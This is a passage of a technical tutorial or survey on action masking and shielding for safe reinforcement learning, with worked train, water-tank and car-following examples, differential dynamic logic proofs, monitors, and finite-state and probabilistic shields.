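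The comparison agents received penalties in the reward, received penalties in the training loss, or used the mask only after training. The researchers tried 50 random weight settings for each kind of penalty and averaged the results over ten training runs, in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles. Constrained DQN was the only agent that obeyed every rule at every step, and it drove close to the desired speed. The penalized agents tended to drive either fast with many violations or slowly with few. The agent that used the mask only after training did worst and never changed lanes.

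These results strongly support masking inside the update, but they do not test the safety rule, because the penalised agents also used the safety check when choosing actions and so committed no safety violations either. The agents differed in speed, comfort and keeping right.

The safety check assumed that other vehicles keep a constant speed. If a car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² for two seconds, it ends up 10 m short of its predicted position. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff point out that such fixed predictions cannot guarantee safety because real drivers may deviate substantially from them. But they list the mask of Mirchevska and colleagues as guaranteeing safety for an infinite time, based on physical limits and traffic rules.

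Kalweit and colleagues also trained an agent on HighD, a dataset with 147 hours of recordings of German motorways filmed from above. They extracted about 20,000 transitions, including some 5,000 lane changes by human drivers. The agent could learn from other people's driving because the update needs only recorded transitions and a mask for each next state. They tested it in the simulator, and none of their agents drove a real car. With 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, it did as well as the agent trained on simulated data, which had learned from 25 times as many transitions. The two differed more with 50 or more vehicles.

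### Learning a one-step cost from data

If nobody can write down a formula for the cost, the designer can estimate it from recorded transitions. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, do this for measurable quantities such as the temperature in a data centre or a robot's distance from a wall. If c̄(s) is the current reading, their model predicts the next one as

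c̄(s′) ≈ c̄(s) + g(s)·a

A small neural network computes g(s), which describes how strongly the action changes the reading. Training minimises the network's squared error on single transitions, so it doesn't require knowing what policy produced the data. The model predicts only one step ahead, whereas a learned safety critic also estimates the risk of later violations.

For the train's speed, g is 1, because one second at a m/s² changes the speed by a. At 10 m/s with a limit of 10.5 m/s, the predicted speed is 11 m/s after accelerating and 8 m/s after braking, so a mask would remove acceleration. Dalal and colleagues' agents chose from a continuous range, so they used the estimate to project unsafe actions onto permitted ones instead. If only one limit C is about to be exceeded, the closest permitted action is a − λg, where λ is (c̄ + g·a − C)/(g·g). For the train, λ is 0.5, so an acceleration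 of 1 m/s² becomes 0.5 m/s². With a short list of actions, they note, a classifier trained on recorded data could be used to remove the unsafe ones, which amounts to a mask.

The formula predicts no change in the reading when a is zero, which is wrong for anything with momentum. A train at 10 m/s with neither power nor brakes still gets 10 m closer to the end point in one second. Accelerating at 1 m/s² (a = +1) brings it 10.5 m closer and braking at 2 m/s² (a = −2) brings it 9 m closer, so no single value of g fits both. The least-squares value is −1.5, which predicts that accelerating would move the train 1.5 m away from the end point. A designer can fix this by adding a term for motion that doesn't depend on the action. The distance covered in one second is then v + a/2, which is exact.

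Dalal and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball that had to stay inside a line segment or a cube, and in the other two it steered a spaceship between walls by firing its engines. They fitted the model to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the correction, the agents never violated a constraint in ten training runs per task. Agents trained with penalties for approaching the boundary committed many violations at every setting, and in the spaceship tasks only the corrected agent learned to reach its target.

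The result of zero constraint violations depended partly on margins the researchers chose. To allow for inertia, they started the correction 0.1 from the edge of a cube one unit wide for the ball, and 0.05 from the walls for the spaceship. Choosing such a margin requires some idea of how far the object will travel before it can turn away.

Low prediction error on held-out data is not enough reason to trust a mask built this way. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the data gave more accurate predictions than when it chose a new random action at every step, but the safety layer performed worse. Several limits can also conflict, leaving no action that satisfies them all. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* extends the linear model to several agents and proposes a way around this problem.

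### When one step is too short

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that actions can have long-term effects, but they restrict their method to systems where adjusting one or a few actions is enough to stay safe. The train example shows what happens outside that restriction. Suppose the only cost is how far the train's next position is past the end point, and the threshold is 0. The train starts 30 m from the end point at 10 m/s, accelerates once, and then brakes for as long as it can.

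| Time | Distance left and speed | Distance left after accelerating | Distance left after braking | Mask allows | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m, 10 m/s | 19.5 m | 21 m | both | 25 m |
| 1 s | 19.5 m, 11 m/s | 8 m | 9.5 m | both | 30.25 m |
| 2 s | 9.5 m, 9 m/s | 0 m | 1.5 m | both | 20.25 m |
| 3 s | 1.5 m, 7 m/s | 6 m past | 4.5 m past | none | 12.25 m |

Each prediction of the next position is exact, but the train still passes the end point at about 6.6 m/s. It entered a dead end after the first second, when it needed 30.25 m to stop and had 19.5 m left. The mask didn't rule out any actions until two seconds later.

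Looking further ahead helps only if the horizon is long enough. After the first acceleration, the violation comes in the fourth second, so a three-step cost would still permit that acceleration. Wang and Althoff note that cars can likewise reach a dead end if they avoid collisions only within a fixed planning horizon. The H-step estimates of Kalweit and colleagues have another problem, because they assume that the agent keeps following its current policy. Under an untrained policy that always accelerates, a train 50 m from the end point would pass it within five seconds. A five-step constraint would therefore forbid accelerating there, although the train could accelerate for one second and then brake safely.

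A fixed margin like the one used for the spaceship would work for the train only if it covered the stopping distance at the highest possible speed. The train needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s but only 1 m from 2 m/s, so a mask that reserved 100 m at every speed would needlessly keep a slow train from getting closer than 100 m.

### Putting the braking distance into the cost

The repair is to make the reserved distance depend on the speed. If the action leaves the train with speed v′ and distance d′, the new cost is

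c(s, a) = v′²/(2B) − d′

with a threshold of 0. Here B is the braking rate, 2 m/s² in the original example. Keeping this cost at or below 0 is the same as the earlier test that the next state satisfies d ≥ v²/2B. At 30 m and 10 m/s, accelerating costs 10.75 and braking costs −5, so the mask allows only braking.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) shows that a one-step test of this kind is enough in general if it checks that every possible next state lies in the largest invariant set. The paper also proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. This result requires dynamics that don't change over time and a filter that blocks only the actions that could leave the set. A more cautious mask may rule out the best safe policy.

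The position-only cost requires knowing the train's position and speed, and the effect of one action over one second. The new cost also requires knowing a braking rate that holds at every speed until the train has stopped. With the rate of 1.6 m/s² found in the test stops, even braking fails the mask's check at 30 m.

In traffic, the cost must also account for the other vehicle's braking. The controller in *SECRM-2D* (2024) must keep enough distance to avoid a crash if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, and the lane-change rules of Pek and colleagues apply the same requirement to the agent's car and the car behind it.

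The formula can also be wrong. If the brakes take half a second to act, a train moving at 10 m/s travels another 5 m before it starts to slow down, so it needs 30 m to stop, but v²/2B gives 25 m. A mask built on this formula would let the train overshoot even if the software computed the cost correctly at every step, so the designer has to prove that the formula fits the dynamics before building the mask.

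## Masks from proofs in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is used to prove properties of systems that mix discrete control decisions with differential equations. An engineer writes a program that contains the physics and the controller's choices, each with a condition for when it is permitted, then proves that no run of the program breaks the safety rule. These conditions become the mask, which allows an action only when its condition holds.

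### The train as a hybrid program

dL works on hybrid programs, which combine ordinary program statements with differential equations. The train needs six kinds of statement.

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a := 1 | set a to 1 |
| ?Q | carry on if Q is true, otherwise abandon this run |
| α ; β | run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| α* | run α any number of times, including zero |
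| {x′ = v & Q} | let x change at rate v for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |

Some of these leave open which program runs (∪), how many times a program repeats (the star), or how long the motion lasts (the differential equation). A safety proof has to hold for every possibility.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a model of the train in this language. The train is at position x with speed v, and the end point is at e. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at A and braking at B. The model has four parts:

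- Init: A, B and T are positive, and x + v²/2B ≤ e
- Ctrl: (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e) ; a := A)
- Plant: t := 0 ; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
- Safe: x ≤ e

Init requires that the train can still stop in time. Ctrl always permits braking but permits accelerating only if the test in front of it, called the guard, is true. Plant starts a clock and moves the train for at most T seconds. The condition v ≥ 0 keeps a braking train from rolling backwards.

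The safety claim is Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe, which means that if Init is true at the start, then Safe is true after any number of rounds of control followed by motion. The arrow means "if … then", and the square brackets mean "after every run of the program inside".

Plant may stop at any moment up to T, so the claim covers every instant of a cycle, including its end, and cycles can differ in length. The star allows any number of cycles, so the claim holds for a journey of any length.

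### Deriving the guard

The guard compares the end point with where the train would stop if it accelerated for one full cycle and then braked. Its left-hand side adds up the parts of that journey, shown here for a train at 10 m/s with A = 1 m/s², B = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s.

| Term | What it stands for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x | current position, taken as the starting point | 0 m |
| vT | distance covered in one cycle at the current speed | 10 m |
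| AT²/2 | extra distance because the train speeds up | 0.5 m |
| (v + AT)²/2B | braking distance from the new speed of 11 m/s | 30.25 m |

The total is 40.75 m, so the train may accelerate only if at least that distance remains. A one-step cost that includes the braking distance gives the same threshold, but in differential dynamic logic the engineer has a precise claim to prove about it.

### Proving the claim with a loop invariant

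Nobody can check an unlimited number of rounds one by one. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a condition Inv that stays true however many rounds have run. The expert has to prove three things about it:

1. Init → Inv. The invariant is true at the start.
2. Inv → Safe. Whenever the invariant is true, the safety rule is too.
3. Inv → [Ctrl; Plant] Inv. If the invariant is true before a round, it is true after it.

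Feng and colleagues use Init itself as the train's invariant, which settles the first point. The second follows because v²/2B is never negative, so x + v²/2B ≤ e implies x ≤ e.

The third has two cases. If the train brakes, its margin is unchanged, as in the earlier example, so x + v²/2B stays the same. If it accelerates for t seconds, x + v²/2B becomes x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/2B. This grows with t and equals the left-hand side of the guard at t = T. The guard was true when the train began to accelerate, so the invariant holds throughout the cycle.

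A badly chosen invariant fails one of the three tests. Suppose the expert tries x ≤ e, which passes the first two tests but fails the third. A train 5 m before the end point and moving at 10 m/s satisfies x ≤ e, but after one second of braking it is 4 m past the end point.

The third test would also expose the earlier problem of brakes that take half a second to act, provided that Plant describes the delay.

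KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, constructs and checks proofs. It breaks a formula down with a small set of axioms. Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* lists one that splits a claim about α ∪ β into a claim about α and a claim about β. Others deal with differential equations. Once only arithmetic on real numbers remains, the software uses quantifier elimination, a procedure that decides whether a statement such as "for all x, v and e …" is true.

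The expert supplies the model, including the guard and the safety rule. The expert usually also has to find the invariant, and difficult models need a script, called a tactic, to guide the prover.

One proof covers many trains, because A, B and T are symbols. An engineer who learns that the brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s² can put that number into the guard and get a threshold of 48.3 m without proving anything again. But this model describes a train that always brakes at exactly 1.6 m/s², and the three test stops ranged from 1.6 to 1.9 m/s². To cover a range, the engineer can replace a := −B with

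a := * ; ?(−2.4 ≤ a ≤ −1.6)

where the star after := stands for any number. Harder braking only shortens the stop, so an invariant with B = 1.6 still works. The program has changed, though, so it needs its own proof.

### From the proved model to the mask

The proof is about Ctrl, and a neural network is a different controller. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, connect the two with monitors, which are tests that run while the system operates. A controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed action, and returns true if Ctrl could have chosen that action in that state. Written out for the train, it is

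a = −B, or (a = A and x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e)

together with the requirement that the decision itself leaves position and speed unchanged.

ModelPlex derives such formulas automatically and proves each one correct. The safety proof has to cover all runs of the program, while a monitor only has to check whether at least one run matches what happened. ModelPlex therefore derives the monitor using dL's second operator, ⟨α⟩, which expresses claims about at least one run. The resulting formula contains no loops or differential equations, so it can be checked by substituting measured values. Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that this means most of the computation happens before the system runs.

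The mask is the set of actions that pass the controller monitor in the current state. For the train at 10 m/s, this set contains both actions at 50 m and only braking at 30 m. At 20 m the train is in a dead end, but the mask still contains braking because Ctrl allows braking without a test. A mask from a controller monitor can therefore include an unsafe action. The proof doesn't cover a train that starts 20 m out, since Init is false for it, so a designer who wants a warning has to check the invariant as well.

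A model monitor also checks the motion. It takes a state, the action and the next state, and returns true only if Ctrl permits the action and Plant can produce that transition. With B = 2 m/s², a train that brakes for one second from 10 m/s must slow to 8 m/s and travel 9 m. The monitor returns false if the train is still moving at 8.4 m/s. It also returns false if the train brakes correctly but its speedometer reads 8.01 m/s, which is another reason to write ranges into the model. If braking may be anywhere between 1.6 and 2.4 m/s², the monitor accepts speeds from 7.6 to 8.4 m/s, as long as the distance is also possible under the model.

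Mitsch and Platzer designed their monitors to trigger a fallback when a check fails, not to serve as masks. They can prove that the fallback keeps the system safe only if the real system's deviation from the model is bounded. Without such a bound, the fallback starts as early as possible but does not guarantee safety.

### Justified speculative control

The step from monitor to mask comes from Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. They call their method justified speculative control. At every step, the learning program does the following:

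1. It runs the model monitor on the last transition.
2. If the transition fits the model, the agent chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor.
3. If it doesn't fit, the agent chooses among all actions.
4. The environment moves to the next state, and the agent learns from the result.

There is no transition to check before the first action, so the first choice always goes through the mask.

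Fulton and Platzer prove that an agent trained this way never violates the safety rule, either during training or under the final policy. The theorem requires that the dL formula has a proof, that the agent starts in a state satisfying Init and observes the full state, and that every transition passes the model monitor. The listed algorithm also assumes that the mask is never empty, while the theory allows learning to stop if it is. Any learning algorithm can be used, because the result doesn't depend on how the agent picks an action from the mask.

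The condition on transitions is the demanding one, and nobody can confirm it in advance. The monitor detects a wrong model only after the system has moved, which was too late for the train with weak brakes.

Once a transition has failed the check, an action that is safe in the model may be unsafe in reality, so Fulton and Platzer conclude that the agent is justified in trying other actions. Whether this is better than using a fixed fallback depends on what has gone wrong. Braking is still the best option for a train with weak brakes, and an untrained agent might accelerate instead. But continuing to brake hard could be the worst choice for a car that is skidding because its wheels have locked.

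The check also covers only the latest transition. Suppose a train 100 m from the end point brakes at 1.6 m/s² when the model has 2 m/s². That transition fails the model monitor, but the train then accelerates exactly as the model predicts. The mask now applies again, still using the wrong braking rate. A careful designer would have the system record the failure, or would replace the model. Fulton and Platzer later worked with several candidate models at once.

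To guide the agent outside the model, they turn the model monitor into a number that measures how badly a transition fits the model, and use it as a reward signal. For the train, this number could be the gap between the predicted 8 m/s and the observed 8.4 m/s. The agent then learns to return to situations that the model describes.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car ahead. Where the model was accurate, the masked agent found safe policies faster than the same algorithm without a mask. Where it was inaccurate, the new reward signal reduced the number of unsafe states. They describe these experiments as preliminary. The second result is also much weaker than the theorem, because it shows a reduction in unsafe states rather than their absence.

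### Using the proof with camera images

The theorem requires the agent to know the exact state. In most simulations the software reads the state from memory, but a robot has to work it out from its sensors. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) therefore trained agents on images and used an object detector to find the positions that the safety check needs.

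The researchers needed only one picture of each safety-relevant object and one background to train the detector. They generated training images by pasting the objects onto the background at different places and angles. Speed and heading came from separate sensors. The detector could ignore objects that earn reward but don't affect safety, because the policy still received the whole image and could learn about them from it.

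The proof assumes that every detected position is within a distance ε of the true one. This goes straight into the guard. Their introductory example is a vehicle approaching an obstacle, much like the train, except that it can choose any acceleration a between −B and A. With d for the measured distance, its condition amounts to

v²/2B + (a/B + 1)(aT²/2 + vT) < d − ε

If ε is 0 and a is A, the left-hand side is the same stopping distance as in the train's guard. With perfect sensors, the minimum braking rate for a train 30 m out at 10 m/s is about 0.95 m/s², as before. If the measured position could be wrong by 1 m, it rises to about 1.15 m/s².

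Hunt and colleagues call the assumption about ε strong. There is no method for verifying that an object detector's errors stay within a bound, and no compelling evidence that bounded errors cover all the ways detectors fail. For example, a detector that misses an obstacle gives no position to which ε could apply. In an earlier preprint, from 2020, Hunt and colleagues had described the full set of assumptions as "mild and reasonable".

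The paper compares this approach with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in four small simulated environments. The table gives the median over at least four training runs.

| Environment | PPO: final reward | PPO: unsafe actions | With safety check: final reward | With safety check: unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 10 | 14,108 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Follow another car at a set distance | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
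| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

In the last environment, hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new messes, which the agent can then clean up for reward. An agent that only maximises reward therefore has a reason to crash on purpose. The safety check prevents this without changing the reward.

Enforcing safety did little to reduce rewards in these experiments, and in the first two environments it clearly increased them. The zero violation counts are weaker evidence that the method would be safe with real cameras. The scenes were simple drawings in which objects were easy to detect, so the experiments hardly tested the assumption of accurate detection, which Hunt and colleagues consider strong.

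When Hunt and colleagues' agent picks an unsafe action, the software substitutes a safe one chosen at random. Krasowski and colleagues classify this as action replacement rather than masking. Hunt and colleagues were wary of rescaling the policy's probabilities over the safe actions, because the agent would then no longer follow the distribution it had learned. They prove that the best policy under replacement is also the best among all safe policies in the original environment. A mask would use the same controller monitor.

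### Saving and reusing proof effort

Hunt and colleagues took their models of car-following and obstacle avoidance from earlier papers. They could use the same obstacle model in two environments with different rewards because the safety model does not include the reward. Someone must still find the right guards for a new kind of machine or a new safety rule.

CESAR, a method that Kabra, Laurent, Mitsch and Platzer published in 2024, automates part of that search. It produces a control envelope, a description like Ctrl that lists the permitted actions and the conditions for each. In Mitsch's account of how such synthesis fits into the design process, the engineer writes a partial model, for example one that lists the actions without saying when each is safe. The software fills in the missing conditions, aiming for the largest safe envelope, and a theorem prover checks the completed model.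 For the train, the engineer would write (?P ; a := −B) ∪ (?Q ; a := A), and the guard derived above is a correct choice of Q. The engineer still has to supply the equations of motion and the safety rule.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) shows that one proof can cover a wide range of driving behavior. It models a car on a single lane with another car ahead or behind. The other car may choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any moment. The controlled car reacts at least every T seconds, and its braking rate may vary between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum.

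The guard for following another car allows an acceleration only if the controlled car would stop more than a car's length short of where the car in front would stop. In this calculation, the controlled car keeps that acceleration for a full cycle and then brakes at the guaranteed minimum, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can.

Suppose both cars are 5 m long and moving at 20 m/s. The car in front can brake at 8 m/s², the controlled car is guaranteed to manage only 5 m/s², and T is one second. The car in front needs 25 m to stop. With distance measured between the same points on the two cars, the mask permits the following:

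| Action for the next second | Distance the controlled car needs to stop | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 40 m | more than 20 m |
| Keep the same speed | 60 m | more than 40 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 85 m | more than 65 m |

The controller they wanted to protect was a neural network that scores three actions (brake, idle and accelerate) and takes the highest-scoring one. They proved that a model with this kind of controller can make only transitions that the general model can also make, so the original safety proof also applies to it. These extra steps took KeYmaera X about 8 seconds, compared with about 36 seconds for the original car-following proof.

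They then tested a trained network in 1,000 simulated runs in which the car in front made emergency stops. All the runs began in states from which the controlled car could avoid a crash. The network alone crashed in 99.6% of the runs. Emergency braking had been rare in training, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. Justified speculative control, which picked the highest-scoring action that passed the monitor, had no crashes and raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5. A version that replaced unsafe actions with a fallback did equally well.

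The controller monitor can also serve as a specification for checking the network itself. A verification program can search all the states in the invariant for ones where the network picks an action that fails the monitor. If it finds none, the network can drive without a mask. Prebet and colleagues tried this on a second network, trained with more emergency braking, which had completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. The program still found 11,059 regions of unsafe behaviour, and simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes when the car in front braked hard. This is a good reason to keep the mask even after a policy has passed its tests.

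### The limits of a proved mask

People have to build the models by hand, and they simplify heavily to keep the proofs manageable. The highway proof covers one lane and two cars. When Prebet and colleagues checked their networks with up to five cars, they assumed each additional car was faster than the one behind it. Proofs for larger systems are possible with enough work. Platzer describes proofs for ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which researchers identified a safe region for each piece of advice the system can give. When they compared these regions with the system's actual advice, they found an encounter in which an instruction not to climb led to a collision that carrying on unchanged would have avoided.

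The arithmetic also becomes harder as models grow. In the worst case, the time needed for quantifier elimination rises doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and each additional car adds at least a position, a speed and an acceleration. All the proofs in the highway study together took about three minutes of computing, including 108 seconds of real arithmetic. The longest proof, which showed that a simplified monitor is equivalent to the original, took 105 seconds. These modest times are for two cars on a straight line and exclude the hours people spent writing the tactics. Hunt and colleagues note that verifying hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so no program can settle every such claim. Checking a finished monitor still takes little computation, and the amount grows only in proportion to the number of object types.

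Even a correct proof applies only to the model. Prebet and colleagues found that "brake" meant different things in their model and in the simulator supplied with the case study. In the model, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setup, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15 m/s. They had to choose a different simulator setting and train new networks.

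The simulated motion still departed from the model so often that the full model monitor would have switched the mask off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues replaced the monitor with a weaker check that the current state lies in the invariant. This was a sensible way to get a working shield, but it drops the test that Fulton and Platzer's theorem depends on. The absence of crashes in 1,000 runs is therefore experimental evidence about this simulator, and the proof alone does not guarantee it.

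An engineer can reduce such mismatches by writing wider ranges into the model, which makes the mask more restrictive, or by using the adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues, which narrow the ranges as measurements come in. Sometimes the error is in the simulator instead of the model. In tests of the second network, Prebet and colleagues found 221 cases in which the car crashed despite making an emergency stop, an outcome their proof rules out. The simulator had calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps.

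## Masks computed from finite models

To build a mask with differential dynamic logic, an expert has to find the guards and usually the invariant. If the safety model has a finite number of states, a program can find the guards and invariant by search. The designer lists the states, marks the forbidden ones and records where each action can lead.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

The search removes dead ends layer by layer:

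1. Start with the set W of all permitted states.
2. Delete from W every state in which each action could lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow the actions that cannot lead outside W.

Suppose a system has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and state 4 is forbidden. The agent can move forward or back by one state, but moving back from state 0 leaves the system there, and both moves from state 3 lead to state 4. Once the system is in state 3, the agent can't avoid state 4.

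| State | Forward leads to | Back leads to | Round 1 | Round 2 | Mask allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | keep | keep | forward, back |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | keep | keep | forward, back |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | keep | keep | back |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | delete | | none |

After the first round, W contains states 0, 1 and 2. Moving forward from state 2 now leads outside W, but moving back doesn't, so state 2 stays in W and the mask removes "forward" there.

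Let Post(s, a) be the set of states that action a could lead to from state s. Each round replaces W with {s ∈ W : Post(s, a) ⊆ W for some action a}, and the final mask at s is {a : Post(s, a) ⊆ W}. The search always reaches a fixed point, a set that another round leaves unchanged, because every earlier round deletes at least one state from a finite list.

The fixed point is the largest invariant set. Each state in it has an action that keeps the system in the set. A deleted state cannot belong to any invariant set, because each of its actions could lead to a forbidden state or to one that the program had already deleted.

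*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the search as solving a safety game. The agent picks an action, and then the environment, as its opponent, picks one of the states that the action could lead to. The agent wins if it never reaches a forbidden state, and W contains the states from which it can win whatever the environment picks. A program can solve the game by working backwards from the forbidden states, in time proportional to the size of the model.

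### Rules about sequences of events

Some rules depend on earlier events as well as the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

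They write these rules in linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences, in which G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that.

The rule depends on how long the valve has been open or closed, which the water level alone doesn't show. A program therefore translates the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that updates at each step and records the history relevant to the rule. Six automaton states are enough here, because the valve has been either open or closed for one second, two seconds, or three or more. The program then pairs every state of the model with every state of the automaton, which gives 600 pairs for 100 one-litre levels, and runs the search on these pairs.

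The valve rule changes the limits on the water level. Without it, the agent could open the valve at up to 97 litres, because the tank gains at most 2 litres before the agent can close it again. With the rule, the tank could gain 6 litres, so the limit drops to 93. Similarly, the tank could lose 3 litres while the valve has to stay closed, so the agent may close it only at 4 litres or more. The designer supplied the flow rates and the rules, and the program computed both limits from them.

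### Shields computed before training

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield from the rules and an abstraction, a conformant model with finitely many states. Engineers can write the abstraction by hand or learn it from data. The tank's abstraction needs the flow limits but not the heater's energy use, which the agent learns about from its rewards.

The resulting game has 602 states. One represents a broken rule, and another, called the paradise state, represents behaviour that the abstraction excludes. The agent always wins from the paradise state, so the shield allows every action there. The proof still holds because it covers only environments that match the abstraction, but the shield stops protecting the tank once an observation contradicts the model.

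Their preemptive shield is an action mask that allows every action that keeps the game in W whatever the next observation is. The agent also receives the shield's current state as an input, because the same water level can have different masks depending on how long the valve has been open.

Their post-posed shield uses action replacement. The agent can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. The designer can assign a rejected action either a penalty or the reward of the action that replaced it. Either way, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

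| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | avoid walls; leave a bomb within two steps | 2 s | no violations, and faster learning |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid | avoid walls and a moving opponent | 0.6 s | best path found only when the agent ranked three actions and received no penalties |
| Car driving round a block | avoid walls | 2 s | no crashes; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
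| *Seaquest*, a submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out; otherwise surface only with a rescued diver | not given | no violations, similar score |
| Water tank | as above | under 1 s | best policy found sooner |

In these experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. But the results are mostly evidence about post-posed shields, and only the car experiment reports computing both kinds of shield. The two grid experiments also used exact abstractions, so they could not show how much reward an agent loses when a crude abstraction blocks harmless actions.

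### Writing a rule for each action instead

Translating a rule into an automaton can be expensive. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, note that in the worst case its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. They avoid the automaton and the game by having the designer write a separate condition for each action, using only the present and the past. For the tank, the conditions are:

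- open: the level is at most 93 litres and, if the valve is closed now, it was also closed at the two previous steps.
- close: the level is at least 4 litres and, if the valve is open now, it was also open at the two previous steps.

The software can evaluate these conditions from only the current features and the truth value of each part of the formula at the previous step, so the work per step doesn't grow with the length of the history. The features, such as the water level and the valve setting, must be labeled, but they can differ from the ones the agent observes.

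The method needs no transition model, but someone still has to supply the numbers 93 and 4, which the safety game derived from the flow rates. If an engineer installs a pump that delivers 3 litres per second, the tank could gain 9 litres in three seconds and the limit should be 90. The mask would still allow the agent to open the valve at 93 litres. The tank could then overflow, because the method guarantees only that the agent follows the written conditions.

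It doesn't guarantee that an action is always available either. Varricchione and colleagues assume this, but their tank conditions violate the assumption if the agent must choose "open" or "close" every second. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 95. "Open" is now forbidden because the level is above 93, and "close" is forbidden because the valve has been open for only one second. The designer could fix this by lifting the level limits only while the three-second rule forces the valve to keep its setting. Solving the safety game would have revealed the problem, because it keeps only states that have a permitted action.

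Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent using their mask can still learn the best policy that obeys the conditions. They also prove that every shield has an equivalent mask of their kind. However, the second proof constructs that mask from the finished shield and gives the mask access to the state of the shield's abstraction. It doesn't show how to find safe conditions without a model.

The method works well when the rules define which actions are permitted and don't require predictions. In one experiment, a robot served drinks and snacks at a party and had to avoid giving alcohol to children or serving anyone the same kind of item twice. An agent that received extra rewards for following the rules broke them a median of 164.5 times. The masked agent, which could not break them, also learned the task faster.

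In another experiment, a boat earned reward for passing checkpoints clockwise and could exploit this by moving back and forth over one of them. For example, the mask allowed it to move west only if its last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one. The masked agent learned to complete laps, while the unmasked agent scored 0 out of 100.

### When every action carries some risk

When outcomes are random, the strict search can rule out every action. Suppose that in the five-state example, every move has a 10% chance of going forward, whatever the agent chose. Moving back from state 2 could now lead to state 3, so the program deletes state 2 as well. It then deletes state 1, because moving back from there could lead to state 2, and finally state 0. The mask then allows no action in any state. A chance of one in a million would have the same effect, because the search depends only on which outcomes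 are possible.

Probabilistic shields allow some risk. Koenighofer and colleagues call an action safe if, after taking it, the agent can still keep the probability of a violation within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε. A program calculates these probabilities by working backwards from the last step, in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

The risk is calculated over three steps, including the one the agent is about to choose. From state 1, "forward" leads to state 2 with two steps left. The safest move there is "back", which has a 10% chance of leading to state 3 and then to state 4, so "forward" carries a 10% risk. From state 1, "back" leads to state 2 only 10% of the time, so its risk is 10% of 10%, or 1%. The table gives the risk of each move and the masks for three thresholds.

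| State | Risk of back | Risk of forward | Mask at ε = 0.5% | Mask at ε = 5% | Mask at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | both | both | both |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | none | back | both |
| 2 | 10% | 100% | none | none | back |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | none | none | none |

If no action passes, the system needs a fallback, such as the action with the lowest risk.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed limit. Their introduction says that the shield blocks an action that raises the probability of a violation by more than δ, which sounds like a difference. The formal definition uses a ratio. It allows action a if

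δ · val(a) ≤ optval

where val(a) is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after a, and optval is the lowest val of any action in that state. The threshold δ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value is stricter. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry at most twice the risk of the safest one. Using the three-step risks in state 1, "forward" passes only if δ is 0.1 or less.

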